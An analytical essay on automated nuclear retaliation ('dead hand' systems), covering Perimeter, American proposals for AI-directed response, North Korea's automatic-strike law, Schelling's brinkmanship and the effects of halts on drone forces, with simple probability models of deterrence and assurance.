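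Writers disagree about how much of this was automatic. Blair (1993), a leading American scholar of nuclear command, called it a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if an attack killed or disabled the top commanders. He pointed to a Soviet exercise in November 1984 in which two long-range missiles flew 40 minutes apart. West Hawaii Today calls the system "partially automatic", and Beudot writes that it could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on its setting. They may disagree partly because they have different steps in mind. Once the command rockets were in the air, missiles could leave their silos even if their crews were dead. That step was automatic in an ordinary sense, even if three officers had to start the process. Yarynich, who worked on the system, denied that it was a traditional doomsday machine, which is a good reason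 to prefer the semi-automatic account for the 1980s. His denial is weaker evidence about Perimeter today, which a former commander of Russia's missile forces has described as improved and still working.

Sources also disagree about what Perimeter was for. Field writes that its purpose was to strengthen deterrence. But Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said it was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis, according to a *Wired* article that WarfareSims quotes in *Perimeter, again*.

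Suppose a leader gets a warning of incoming missiles that has a one in ten chance of being real. If he launches at once, nine times out of ten he starts a nuclear war by mistake. If he waits, he has a one in ten chance of dying with his missiles unfired. A backup that will retaliate after his death removes most of the reason to hurry, so he can wait and see whether anything explodes. This purpose also fits better with the Soviet Union's decision to keep Perimeter secret, since a backup can calm leaders who know about it even if the enemy doesn't.

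### Proposals for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known modern case for an automated response. They feared that a president would not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They suggested that the president might approve responses in advance, and that artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct it.

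They also discussed three alternatives: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first if intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and placing missiles near an adversary's borders so that it would face the same time pressure. They acknowledged weaknesses in their own idea, noting that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war that way. They added that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, not which option the United States chose.

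Their follow-up five years later in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, takes a firmer position and describes a system with two modes. Soon after taking office, the president would review possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar strike. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming strike to one of the chosen responses and authorise that response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would assess the data, and any disagreement between them would go to a person. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and inform the adversary of the switch.

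The best part of their argument is that killing the president gains the enemy much less if the order to retaliate already exists. Lowther and McGiffin claim that after learning of Perimeter, the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If that is right, it is a rare case of a dead hand changing an opponent's plans. But they mention it only in passing, and the United States had other reasons to spare Soviet leaders, such as wanting someone alive to agree to end a war.

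They also argue that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, and that an American system would serve a similar purpose. Their own design does not fit this argument very well, because Perimeter checked for explosions and a lost connection to the General Staff, whereas the American system in automatic mode would respond to weapons still in the air. A president who turned it on would give up the chance to wait out a doubtful warning. A version that waited for nuclear explosions could keep that benefit, but it would do less to solve the problem of time that led them to propose an automated system.

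Critics also doubt that warning time has become so short. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives more warning than an ordinary intercontinental missile because it is slower on a long flight, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast have been a danger for decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that a country sure of its ability to strike back can tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either, so it saves lives only if it deters the attack.

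### North Korea's law on automatic strikes

North Korea has made the most explicit public promise of automatic retaliation. Under a September 2022 law, if a hostile attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning against decapitation strikes, which South Korea and the United States had simulated in joint exercises.

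The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over any use of nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic strike. The analyst Ankit Panda, in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, suggested the wording may mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim were dead. "Automatically" may therefore describe people carrying out standing orders, since the clause does not require a machine.

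North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's Unification Ministry disclosed the changes in May. Under the new Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and "may also delegate" authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation (Institute for the Study of War, *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*, 2026). North Korea published the full text in November, confirming the earlier reports (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, 2026).

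Some newspapers reported a bigger change. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* said the new constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim dies, but the clause it quoted is nearly word for word the one from 2022. Despite its headline, Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* places the automatic clause in the nuclear policy law and the power to delegate in the constitution. The new part is therefore delegation, which gives the decision to other people rather than making it automatic.

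The likely motive is fear of an attack that removes the country's leadership. The Institute for the Study of War points to South Korean plans for precision strikes on North Korea's leaders, and to the risk that dispersed missile units would lose contact with the capital. Bulin adds that American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026 and that Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in February. Park Won-gon, a professor quoted by Kwon (2026) in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, thinks the framework could allow an automatic nuclear response even if Kim could not decide. But the Institute for the Study of War is unsure whether Kim would delegate, because he also wants absolute control of his armed forces.

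The condition in the 2022 law is also vague. A conventional missile that hit a headquarters might endanger the command system without killing Kim or starting a nuclear war. In Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, analysts warned that delegating Kim's launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis would make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. An officer who had lost contact with the capital would have to guess whether the leadership had been attacked or a cable had broken.

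### Surviving the leaders and escaping their control

People who want a dead hand often argue that retaliation must survive the leaders' death and that living leaders must be unable to stop it, as if these were the same claim. Kahn's machine meets both requirements, but the real and proposed systems are mostly designed to ensure that retaliation survives the leaders' death.

| System | What sets it off | What living leaders can do | Who can decline if the leaders are dead |
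|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn's machine | Five nuclear explosions over the United States | Nothing | Nobody |
| Perimeter, on the semi-automatic account | Signs of nuclear explosions | Leave it off, or decide for themselves while the link works | The officers in the bunker |
| Proposed American system in automatic mode | Incoming weapons | Presumably switch it back to manual before an attack | Nobody, unless the algorithms disagree |
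| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system | Unclear, since Kim keeps sole authority | Probably an official or command body |

A small model shows how much each claim adds. Let *d* be the chance that an attack kills the leaders before they can respond, *r* the chance that living leaders retaliate, and *m* the chance that a backup retaliates once they are dead. The chance of retaliation is

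*p* = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *d* × *m*.

Suppose that *r* is 90% and that a surprise strike on the capital has an 80% chance of killing the leaders. Without a backup, *p* is only 18%. An attacker who would gain 50 from the strike and lose 100 if there were retaliation benefits from attacking whenever *p* is below 50%, so it attacks. With a backup that works 90% of the time, *p* rises to 90% and the attacker is deterred. If living leaders also lose the power to stop the retaliation, so that *r* becomes 100%, *p* rises only to 92%. In this case almost all of the benefit comes from the backup's ability to retaliate after the leaders are dead.

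The second claim matters more when the living leaders are weak. Under the ten-official law, with each official 90% reliable, *r* was about 35%. If the attacker tries to kill all ten and the backup exists, *p* is 79%. If it leaves them alive, *p* is only 35%, so the backup leads it to spare the officials but doesn't deter it from attacking. Making the force unstoppable would close this gap, but so would leaving only one of the ten with a switch, which brings *r* back to 90%.

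O'Brien's alternatives to an American dead hand address only the first claim, because none of them stops a living president from calling off the retaliation. He suggests mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying a "letter of last resort", a leader's sealed instruction to the crew in case the government is destroyed.

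### Errors, intruders and wars that nobody can end

The most familiar objection is malfunction. Horowitz notes that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated data. Keeping a person in the loop may not fully solve this, because of automation bias. Field describes an experiment with pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that had never existed. A person can still recognize a false alarm, as a Soviet officer did with a missile warning in 1983.

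Lowther and McGiffin reply that redundancy would help. The United States already checks satellite warnings of a launch against radar, and they would add several algorithms that all have to agree. They also point out that none of the roughly three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 has caused a nuclear explosion. The value of redundancy depends on whether the errors are independent. If three algorithms each make a particular mistake once in 1,000 cases, independently, all three make it together once in a billion. If the same bad satellite data fools all of them, they still make it together once in 1,000 cases. The safety record of the bombs is also a weak comparison, because a bomb in an accident only has to stay inert, while a dead hand also has to fire in an attack. Sending disagreements between the algorithms to a person is little help if the attack has killed everyone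 with authority to settle them.

Hostile interference makes this worse. O'Brien expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to attack the sensors and communications once fighting starts. He observes that a Go program always has complete information about the board, but a nuclear command system could not confirm that its data was real. If its designers made it ignore strange data, it might ignore a real attack as well. An irrevocable force has one advantage, which is that an enemy cannot halt it with a forged stop order. But an intruder could still set it off by faking an attack, and then nobody could correct the mistake.

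Using the automatic mode only in a crisis would reduce the risk of firing wrongly. If a system left on automatic for a year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly, two weeks of use would reduce that to about 1 in 26,000. But false data, damaged sensors and unusual military movements are most likely in a crisis, so the real reduction would be smaller.

Another objection is that a state which cannot stop its retaliation cannot bargain over it. O'Brien says that controlling escalation requires up-to-date knowledge of the enemy, one's own forces and the damage at home. Lowther and McGiffin answer that the president would choose a separate response for each kind of attack, so a limited strike could meet a limited reply. This improves on Kahn's machine, which has only one response. But the president would have made those choices in peacetime, perhaps years earlier, and the software would pick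 the nearest match even if the enemy had just offered a ceasefire.

This objection is much more serious for drones that may fight for weeks than for ballistic missiles, because the enemy needs a way to end the attacks by giving in. A state could provide one by making only the first strikes impossible to call off and keeping the ability to halt all later ones.

Finally, retaliation may serve nobody by the time it happens. A machine can fire by mistake even when no enemy has knowingly defied the threat, so the usual reply, that a state never has to carry out a threat that works, does not fully answer this objection.

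O'Brien also objects that a computer cannot be held accountable and so should never decide on the deaths of millions. Lowther and McGiffin can answer that the president has already made the decision. That is partly right, since the president would be responsible for the list of responses, but nobody could check whether the software had chosen the right one.

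## The case that a risk of retaliation is enough

A threat can deter even if the state making it would never deliberately carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and returned to it in *The Manipulation of Risk*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A government that says it will start a nuclear war over Berlin is hard to believe, because it would be choosing its own destruction. But the government might send an armoured column to the city, and the fighting could grow into a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The Soviet Union would then have reason to fear the column, even if it was sure that no American president would choose such a war.

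If this is right, the threat can still work despite the ten officials. The neighbour may expect one of them to try to stop the drones and still not attack, if the order is likely enough to fail or come too late.

### Two climbers on loose ground

Schelling imagined two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too. If the ground were firm and the edge clearly marked, walking up to it would frighten nobody. But on loose pebbles in a gusty wind, one climber can frighten the other by stepping closer, because he might slip even if he wants to live. This is brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. According to the political scientists Pauly and McDermott in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), the theory predicts that the climber who cares more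 about winning will accept more risk and the other will give in first.

The chance of retaliation has to come from outside the state's control. Schelling warns that a government which says only that it "may" retaliate admits that it has kept the decision for itself, and the enemy will guess that the government would rather not be hurt. It also cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes events harder to control. For example, rocking a rowing boat is more convincing than saying you will tip it over.

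Schelling's ideal tool for this is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of starting total war, until the enemy complies, and the owner cannot stop it. At 1% a day, the chance of war within 30 days would be 26%, so the enemy has a strong reason to comply soon and time to do so.

An off switch would weaken the box, because an enemy who thinks the owner can end the risk may refuse to withdraw and wait for him to end it. Schelling therefore prefers risks that only the enemy's withdrawal can end. But he adds that even a risk the owner can stop may be better than nothing, since it turns a dispute the owner would have lost by default into a contest of nerves.

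Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model such a contest on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Their game has thirteen rounds, one for each day of the crisis, and either side can concede in any round. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that starts at 1% and rises to 100% in the last round. Neither side knows how bad a disaster would be for the other. Players who fear disaster most concede early, so anyone still playing late is probably tough. Under the model's numbers, which are partly guesses, a tenth of possible players on each side would never concede. About one crisis in a hundred would therefore pit two such players against each other and end in disaster.

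In these terms, a working halt gives a state the ability to concede. The state can still play, but its neighbour will wonder how many rounds the most nervous of the ten officials will last before ordering a halt.

### How much risk is worth threatening

Schelling observes that a threat, unlike a promise, hurts its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds. If a threat were certain to work, it could be as terrible as its maker liked. But a state may misjudge its enemy, its warning may not get through, or the enemy's troops may have gone too far to stop. A state that has threatened certain disaster must then suffer it or show that it was bluffing. If it has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, it can carry out the threat and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping.

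This puts an upper limit on the risk as well as a lower one. As before, the threat can work only if *p*, the chance of retaliation, is above *G*/*C*, the attacker's gain divided by its loss. Let *B* be what the state gains if the threat prevents an attack, and *L* what it loses if the retaliation happens, since the enemy will probably hit back. Let *d* now be the chance that the enemy attacks for reasons that no threat would change.

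With probability 1 − *d* the threat works and the state gains *B*. With probability *d* it fails, and the state then has a chance *p* of losing *L*. On average the threat is worth

(1 − *d*) × *B* − *d* × *p* × *L*.

This is positive, and so better than making no threat, when *p* is below ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*B* / *L*). The risks worth threatening are therefore those in the range

*G* / *C* < *p* < ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*B* / *L*).

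Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker gains 10 from attacking and loses 100 from retaliation, while the state gains 20 from deterring the attacker and loses 100 if the retaliation happens. Let *d* be 0.3. The range then runs from 10% to about 47%. (Schelling's own version assumes that retaliation also wipes out the attacker's gain, which lowers the bottom of the range to 9.1%.) Certain retaliation is too dangerous to threaten, because the threat would leave the state worse off by 16 on average. A halt that leaves a 35% risk falls inside the range, and the threat is then worth 3.5 to the state. An 11% risk would be better, because it would deter the same attackers and be worth 10.7, which is why Schelling advises the lowest risk that works.

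The top of the range depends heavily on *d*, which no government knows.

| Chance that the enemy attacks anyway | Highest risk worth threatening | Is a 35% risk worth threatening? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Certain retaliation | yes |
| 20% | 80% | yes |
| 30% | 47% | yes |
| 40% | 30% | no |
| 50% | 20% | no |
| 60% | 13% | no |
| 70% | None that deters | no |

The calculation also assumes only two kinds of attacker: those who stay at home once the risk passes 10%, and those whom nothing deters. Schelling compares them to burglars who steal for money and burglars who steal for fun. If attackers vary more smoothly, a low risk can be worse for the state than none. Suppose that every attacker can be deterred, and that the attacker's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A 10% risk then deters only a quarter of attackers. The other three-quarters attack and expose the state to the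 risk of disaster, so it loses 2.5 on average. A 40% risk deters all of them, and the state gains 20. So a state that does not know how much its neighbour wants the territory has a reason to threaten more than the minimum.

### What a halt leaves to chance

A halt that always worked and that somebody always used would reduce *p* to zero. Real halts leave some risk, either because nobody uses them or because they fail. If *h* is the chance that somebody orders a stop and *f* the chance that the order fails or comes too late, then

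*p* = (1 − *h*) + *h* × *f*.

The 35% chance of retaliation with ten officials who are each 90% reliable assumes that every stop order works. If a fifth of stop orders fail, the chance rises to 48%, slightly more than the state should want to threaten in the example above. Even if the neighbour is certain that somebody will order a stop, it then faces a 20% chance of retaliation, which is enough to deter it.

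A broken radio link is a more dependable source of risk than the officials' reluctance to stop the drones. The link stays broken however much the officials want peace, so it leaves something to chance in Schelling's sense. Their reluctance is closer to the "may" that he thought unconvincing, because they can choose peace when the moment comes. He counts group decisions as a source of real chance, since the members disagree and the result can depend on who is in the room. During the missile crisis McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's National Security Adviser, first favoured doing nothing and then, according to Dixit and colleagues, shifted towards a surprise air attack. But the neighbour can predict ten people with a switch each more easily than a committee that has to agree, because it only needs to know that at least one of the ten is likely to use the switch.

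The attacker also affects *f*. An army that opens a war by jamming its enemy's communications usually hopes to prevent a response. But if the enemy's drones fly unless somebody stops them, jamming would interfere with the stop order and make retaliation more likely, which gives the attacker some reason not to jam.

The argument is much weaker for purely conventional forces. In the earlier conventional example, where the attacker would lose only 20, retaliation had to be more than 50% likely to deter, so a small leftover risk would not deter the attacker. If the state would also lose only 20 in the fighting that follows, it can bear that loss and threaten certain retaliation instead of a risk of it.

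Conventional fighting between nuclear powers is different because it can escalate. Schelling argued that the threat of a limited war includes both the damage it does and the risk that it will become a general war. Suppose drone retaliation causes each side a direct loss of 20 and carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which each side loses 1,000. The expected loss rises from 20 to 70, and with the other figures unchanged, the range of useful risks runs from 14% to 67%. Some of this danger would remain even if the stop order worked perfectly on the drones, because they might already have sunk a ship and the other side might be responding.

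### Whether to want an unreliable halt

There are several reasons not to make a halt unreliable on purpose, though a government might be tempted to if a halt that sometimes fails deters better than a perfect one. Schelling says that putting "too much safety" in a threat may degrade it.

First, the government would have to keep the risk between 10% and 47%, and it probably couldn't, because people in a crisis can't estimate the risk that precisely. Dixit and colleagues define brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control", which is much harder to manage than a roulette wheel. In the Cuban missile crisis, the risk of war had to be high enough for Khrushchev to give way and low enough for Kennedy to bear. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. Kennedy thought it was 20% on the day the blockade began, and others attribute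 to him a later estimate of between 33% and 50%. Ellsberg came to believe that the higher figures were right, because he had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

Some of the risk in 1962 did not help anyone bargain. On 27 October the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The rules required three officers to agree, and only two did. The American navy did not know that the submarine carried such a weapon, so the danger gave the Soviet Union no leverage while it lasted. A secretly faulty halt would likewise create danger without leverage. But a state can hardly advertise the fault, and Schelling expects governments to avoid pointing out their own weaknesses. The neighbour might also suspect that engineers who had deliberately made the halt unreliable had kept a working one for themselves.

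A faulty halt also matters in false alarms. A link that fails 35% of the time will fail just as often when the drones misclassify a training exercise as an invasion. If such an error has a 2% chance of happening each year, the state has a 13% chance of striking an innocent neighbour within twenty years. If the halt fails only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 0.4%.

Schelling allows for threats that can be triggered even when the enemy has complied. Such threats narrow the range from both ends. With the earlier figures, if a neighbour who stays at home is a fifth as likely to be struck as one who attacks, the threat deters only if *p* is above 12.5%, because the neighbour compares the risk of attacking with the risk of doing nothing. The threat benefits the state only if *p* is below 32%, so the 35% risk is no longer worth threatening. If a peaceful neighbour is half as likely to be struck,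 the range shrinks to between 20% and 21.5%.

A state can usually get the same effect in a better way, by making only part of its force impossible to recall. Schelling shows that in a simple case a 15% chance of a punishment is equivalent to a certain punishment 15% as large. Chance is useful mainly when a threat is too big and cannot be divided, like a single bomb. A fleet of a hundred drones is easy to divide. Suppose a neighbour would lose 100 if the whole fleet attacked and 15 if fifteen drones did. The state can make fifteen drones impossible to recall and give the other eighty-five a halt that works. A neighbour that would gain 10 by attacking is then deterred, even if it is certain that an official will stop every drone that can be stopped. The fifteen could still attack by mistake, but the damage would be limited without relying on luck.

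### Deterrence without special commitments

Bundy later went further than Schelling. He argued that uncertainty about what would happen in a nuclear war deters by itself, without any declared policy or special commitment, and he called this "existential deterrence". A leader who considers attacking a nuclear power cannot rule out a nuclear reply, regardless of that country's laws or its leaders' speeches. Because some risk is always present, nobody has to raise it deliberately to deter an attack.

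If Bundy was right, the number of people who can halt a nuclear force hardly matters. Suppose the attacker would lose 10,000 from a nuclear reply instead of 100. The chance of a reply would then have to exceed only 0.1% to deter an attack that would gain 10. The threat would still deter with up to 65 halt holders who each stop a real retaliation 10% of the time, compared with 21 before. No plausible reading of the statute would make an attack safe, so the neighbour would not need to study it.

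The claim that a risk of retaliation is enough to deter is difficult to test. Schelling suggested that the danger of accidental war might help to explain why the Soviet Union had not caused more trouble in the 1950s, but it may have had many other reasons for restraint. He also pointed out that a government that takes such a risk and gets away with it has not shown that the risk was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. That is fair, but it means that neither peace nor a successful provocation is strong evidence against the theory.

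Existential deterrence is most plausible against an attack on a nuclear power's homeland, where the attacker could lose everything. It does little for a state that relies on drones to protect a reef it disputes with a neighbour, because the neighbour can survive retaliation by the drones and may believe that the conflict will stay small.

### Somebody still has to choose

Pauly and McDermott think that both Bundy's kind of argument and Schelling's leave out a step. Unless someone has built a doomsday machine, an accident in a crisis does not launch a nuclear war by itself, because a leader has to decide how to respond. Leaders often have time to keep an accident from escalating. In 1962 American nuclear bombers flew past their usual turning points towards Soviet air space, and Khrushchev only protested.

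The political scientist Robert Powell had made a related objection in 1985. He argued that if both sides can destroy each other and neither acts irrationally, each will stop short of the final step, so little is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott accept that starting such a war would be irrational but reply that leaders are not always rational. Leaders may be humiliated, frightened or furious, and they may misread the other side's intentions. Nobody can be sure how a particular leader will react, and this uncertainty gives nuclear threats their force even though a person remains in control. Pauly and McDermott identify three sources of this uncertainty: accidents that leaders may overreact to, leaders' limited control over themselves, and their limited control over other people.

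Their argument concerns nuclear crises between states that can both retaliate after a first strike, and they say it may not apply elsewhere. An automated force changes the argument because its drones fly unless somebody stops them, so an official who is too angry to show mercy can let the retaliation happen by doing nothing.

This makes the number of halt holders important again. Suppose an attacker is deterred only if the chance of retaliation is above 10%, and that after an attack each official has a 30% chance of being too angry to stop the drones, and would otherwise stop them. The chance of retaliation is 30% with one official, but it falls to 9% with two who react independently, which is too low to deter the attacker. As in the earlier calculation, the number matters much less if the officials react alike, which they might after an attack that burned the capital.

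### Brinkmanship with automated forces

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, sets out and then rejects the case that automation gives Schelling the black box he wanted. A machine whose response depends only on what the enemy does, and whose rules the enemy knows, leaves less room for doubt about whether retaliation will come. Schelling thought that the more automatic the device, the less reason an enemy would have to test its owner's nerve.

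Johnson nevertheless concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely bargaining benefit. Like O'Brien, he fears that an enemy could interfere with the machine. Fast machines also leave people less time to interpret signals, which matters because a state in a crisis often needs to show that it is willing to fight but is holding back for now. McDermott (2026) warns that new weapons, including those that use AI, increase time pressure and the risk of misperception and miscalculation. Johnson describes his arguments as mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate. They give reasons to expect trouble but do not show how much more likely war becomes.

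He does see one advantage in risks that come from outside the leaders' control. When the danger comes from machinery, a crisis is less of a test of will, and a leader may lose less reputation by stepping back. An official who halts the drones could say he distrusted the software, which is less embarrassing than admitting he was afraid. That would make peace easier to reach, but it would also make it easier to halt the drones during a real attack.

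Johnson also describes two habits of mind that make leaders underestimate the risk of accidents. They overrate their own control over events, and they think their enemies are more disciplined and centrally directed than those enemies really are. A government with the first habit will put too much trust in its ability to halt its drones. If the neighbour has the second habit, a failed halt could be especially dangerous. The neighbour has read that any one of ten people can stop the drones. If an official orders a halt but the link fails and the drones keep coming, the neighbour may well conclude that all ten chose not to stop them.

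## The case that a visible halt lowers the danger of war

Supporters of a visible halt base their case on assurance, the promise to spare a target that complies. They argue that an owner who cannot stop a force once it is moving cannot keep that promise, so the target may as well keep fighting.

Suppose the neighbour has seized a port that it values at 10, and the drones then inflict 2 in damage on the neighbour every day for 20 days. If nobody can call the drones off, the neighbour loses 40 to the strikes whether it leaves the port or stays, so it stays. If leaving would end the strikes, it could save 40 by giving up 10. At the start, it should leave if it believes there is more than a 25% chance that the strikes will then stop. After ten days, only 20 in damage remains, so the chance has to be above 50%. After fifteen days, leaving gains it nothing, even if the strikes are certain to stop.

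Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, recalls a footnote in which Schelling made a similar observation about his children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already."

### The assurance dilemma

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, set out to explain why strong states so often fail at coercion. American threats have worked 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. The usual explanation is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or that it could bear the punishment. Pauly adds that a target may believe a threat completely and still defy it, because it expects to be punished whether or not it complies.

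He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. Troops massed on a border show that a state is ready to invade, but they may also be there because it has already decided to. Making the force harder to use reassures the target but makes the threat hard to believe.

Punishment can follow compliance for several reasons. The threatening state may have wanted a war all along. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that meeting only one doesn't prevent it. It may learn something from the concession that makes it angrier or greedier. Or it may lose control of others who can punish on their own. The last of these happened in 1757, when the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry and let the British garrison retreat. His Native allies, who had expected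 plunder as their only pay, attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties.

A government whose drones ignored a stop order would, like Montcalm, have lost control of its forces. A working halt addresses this problem, but not greed or a hidden wish for war.

The ten-official law makes the promise to stop more credible for the same reason that it makes the threat less credible, which is that any one official can order a stop. Suppose that, if the neighbour withdraws, each official has an 80% chance of ordering a stop, independently of the others. A stop is then practically certain, whereas if all ten had to agree, the chance would be only 11%. But if each official could also restart the drones, the neighbour would have to fear that any one of them might do so after it had withdrawn. The neighbour is therefore most reassured when many people can stop the force and few can start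 it.

### Four nuclear programmes and an oil embargo

Pauly uses archives, interviews and captured recordings to test his argument on attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up their nuclear programmes.

South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Their documents suggest they expected no relief from sanctions while apartheid lasted, whatever they did about the bomb. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and defied the inspectors.

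Libya agreed to disarm in 2003. The invasion of Iraq that year had made American threats highly credible, yet Muammar Qaddafi responded by asking for assurances. Britain and the United States privately showed him intelligence they already had, so that conceding would not incriminate him, and they kept people who might wreck the deal out of the talks. Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy. By Pauly's account, Iran entered negotiations only once a credible threat of Israeli attack had passed, which is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions.

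Iran's decision to scale back its weapons work in 2003 fits this argument less well, because Iran acted out of fear of an American attack even though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly answers that the concession was only partial, and that a target will risk relying on a weaker promise when the threatened punishment is severe enough.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's concluding chapter, applies the argument to the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan. When Japan offered concessions in the late summer, President Roosevelt added conditions, and in November he added ten more. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision.

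These cases are good evidence that targets worry about punishment after they comply. They are weaker evidence about halts, because they all concern compellence and people deciding whether to lift sanctions or hold back an attack. Pauly expects promises to be easier to believe in deterrence, where the punishment has not begun, but a neighbour with drones already overhead is in the harder, compellent situation. Libya and Iran also show that a state's ability to hold back is little guarantee that it will. The United States and Britain could have kept their promises, but they helped to topple Qaddafi in 2011, and the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran in 2018.

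Pauly leaves open the question of when giving up the ability to back down weakens the promise as well as strengthening the threat, but he suggests that the dilemma would ease if a target could retreat out of range. For example, if drones could only fight inside a disputed strip of sea, a ship that left the strip would be safe without anyone ordering a halt. The state could then reassure its neighbour without giving anyone else the power to halt the drones. This does not help with drones that strike ports and airfields, which cannot move out of range.

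### How fear of attack feeds on itself

A halt might also prevent wars that neither side wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how a small chance of attack can grow when each side worries that the other fears an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

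A simplified version shows the multiplier. Let *b* be the chance that a side attacks for reasons other than fear, including error, and let *t* be how strongly fear tempts it to strike first. If the two sides are alike, the chance *x* that each attacks is

*x* = *b* + *t* × *x*, which gives *x* = *b* / (1 − *t*).

If *b* is 10%, the chance of an enemy attack is 20% when *t* is 0.5 and 50%, five times the original danger, when *t* is 0.8. Suppose each country would lose 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Its leaders should then strike if they put the chance of an enemy attack above 40%, so both sides have reason to strike when *t* is 0.8.

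In the next case, one or both sides have a halt that catches most errors, which lowers *b* from 10% to 2%. With *t* still at 0.8, the chances are as follows.

| Who has a halt | Chance that A attacks | Chance that B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Only A, in secret | 42% | 50% |
| Only A, and B knows | 28% | 32% |
| Both, and both know | 10% | 10% |

A secret halt prevents some of A's errors but leaves B as frightened as before. If B knows about the halt, B has less to fear from A, and A in turn has less to fear from B. So in this model, a halt that only A has makes both sides safer.

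The result depends on the halt catching errors and doing nothing else. If it also persuades B that A would call off its retaliation, B has more to gain from a deliberate attack. If that raises B's own *b* from 10% to 20%, the halt has made things worse, because the chance that A attacks is back at 50% and the chance that B attacks is 60%.

A halt also does not remove the advantage of striking first. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect swarms of small drones to increase that advantage, because swarms cost little, spare the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against. They might attack antennas, sensors or political leaders. Even if nobody expected a swarm to disarm a nuclear power, the possibility of such an attack could make its government more nervous.

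The ability to halt an attack can also encourage a state to launch too readily. Leaders who would need a 40% chance of being attacked before launching something they couldn't recall might send up recallable drones at 10%, as a precaution. The neighbour sees only that drones are coming. It may suspect that the talk of recall is a cover, like the negotiations Japan continued in 1941 after it had decided on war.

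### Exchanges too fast for people

So far the fear has built up slowly enough for people to think, but Altmann and Sauer describe a crisis in which it builds too fast for that. Two opposing swarms are close together, and each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, perhaps by shooting before it loses its own weapons. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the shooting. Neither side could have rehearsed what happens next, because neither can test its software against the enemy's.

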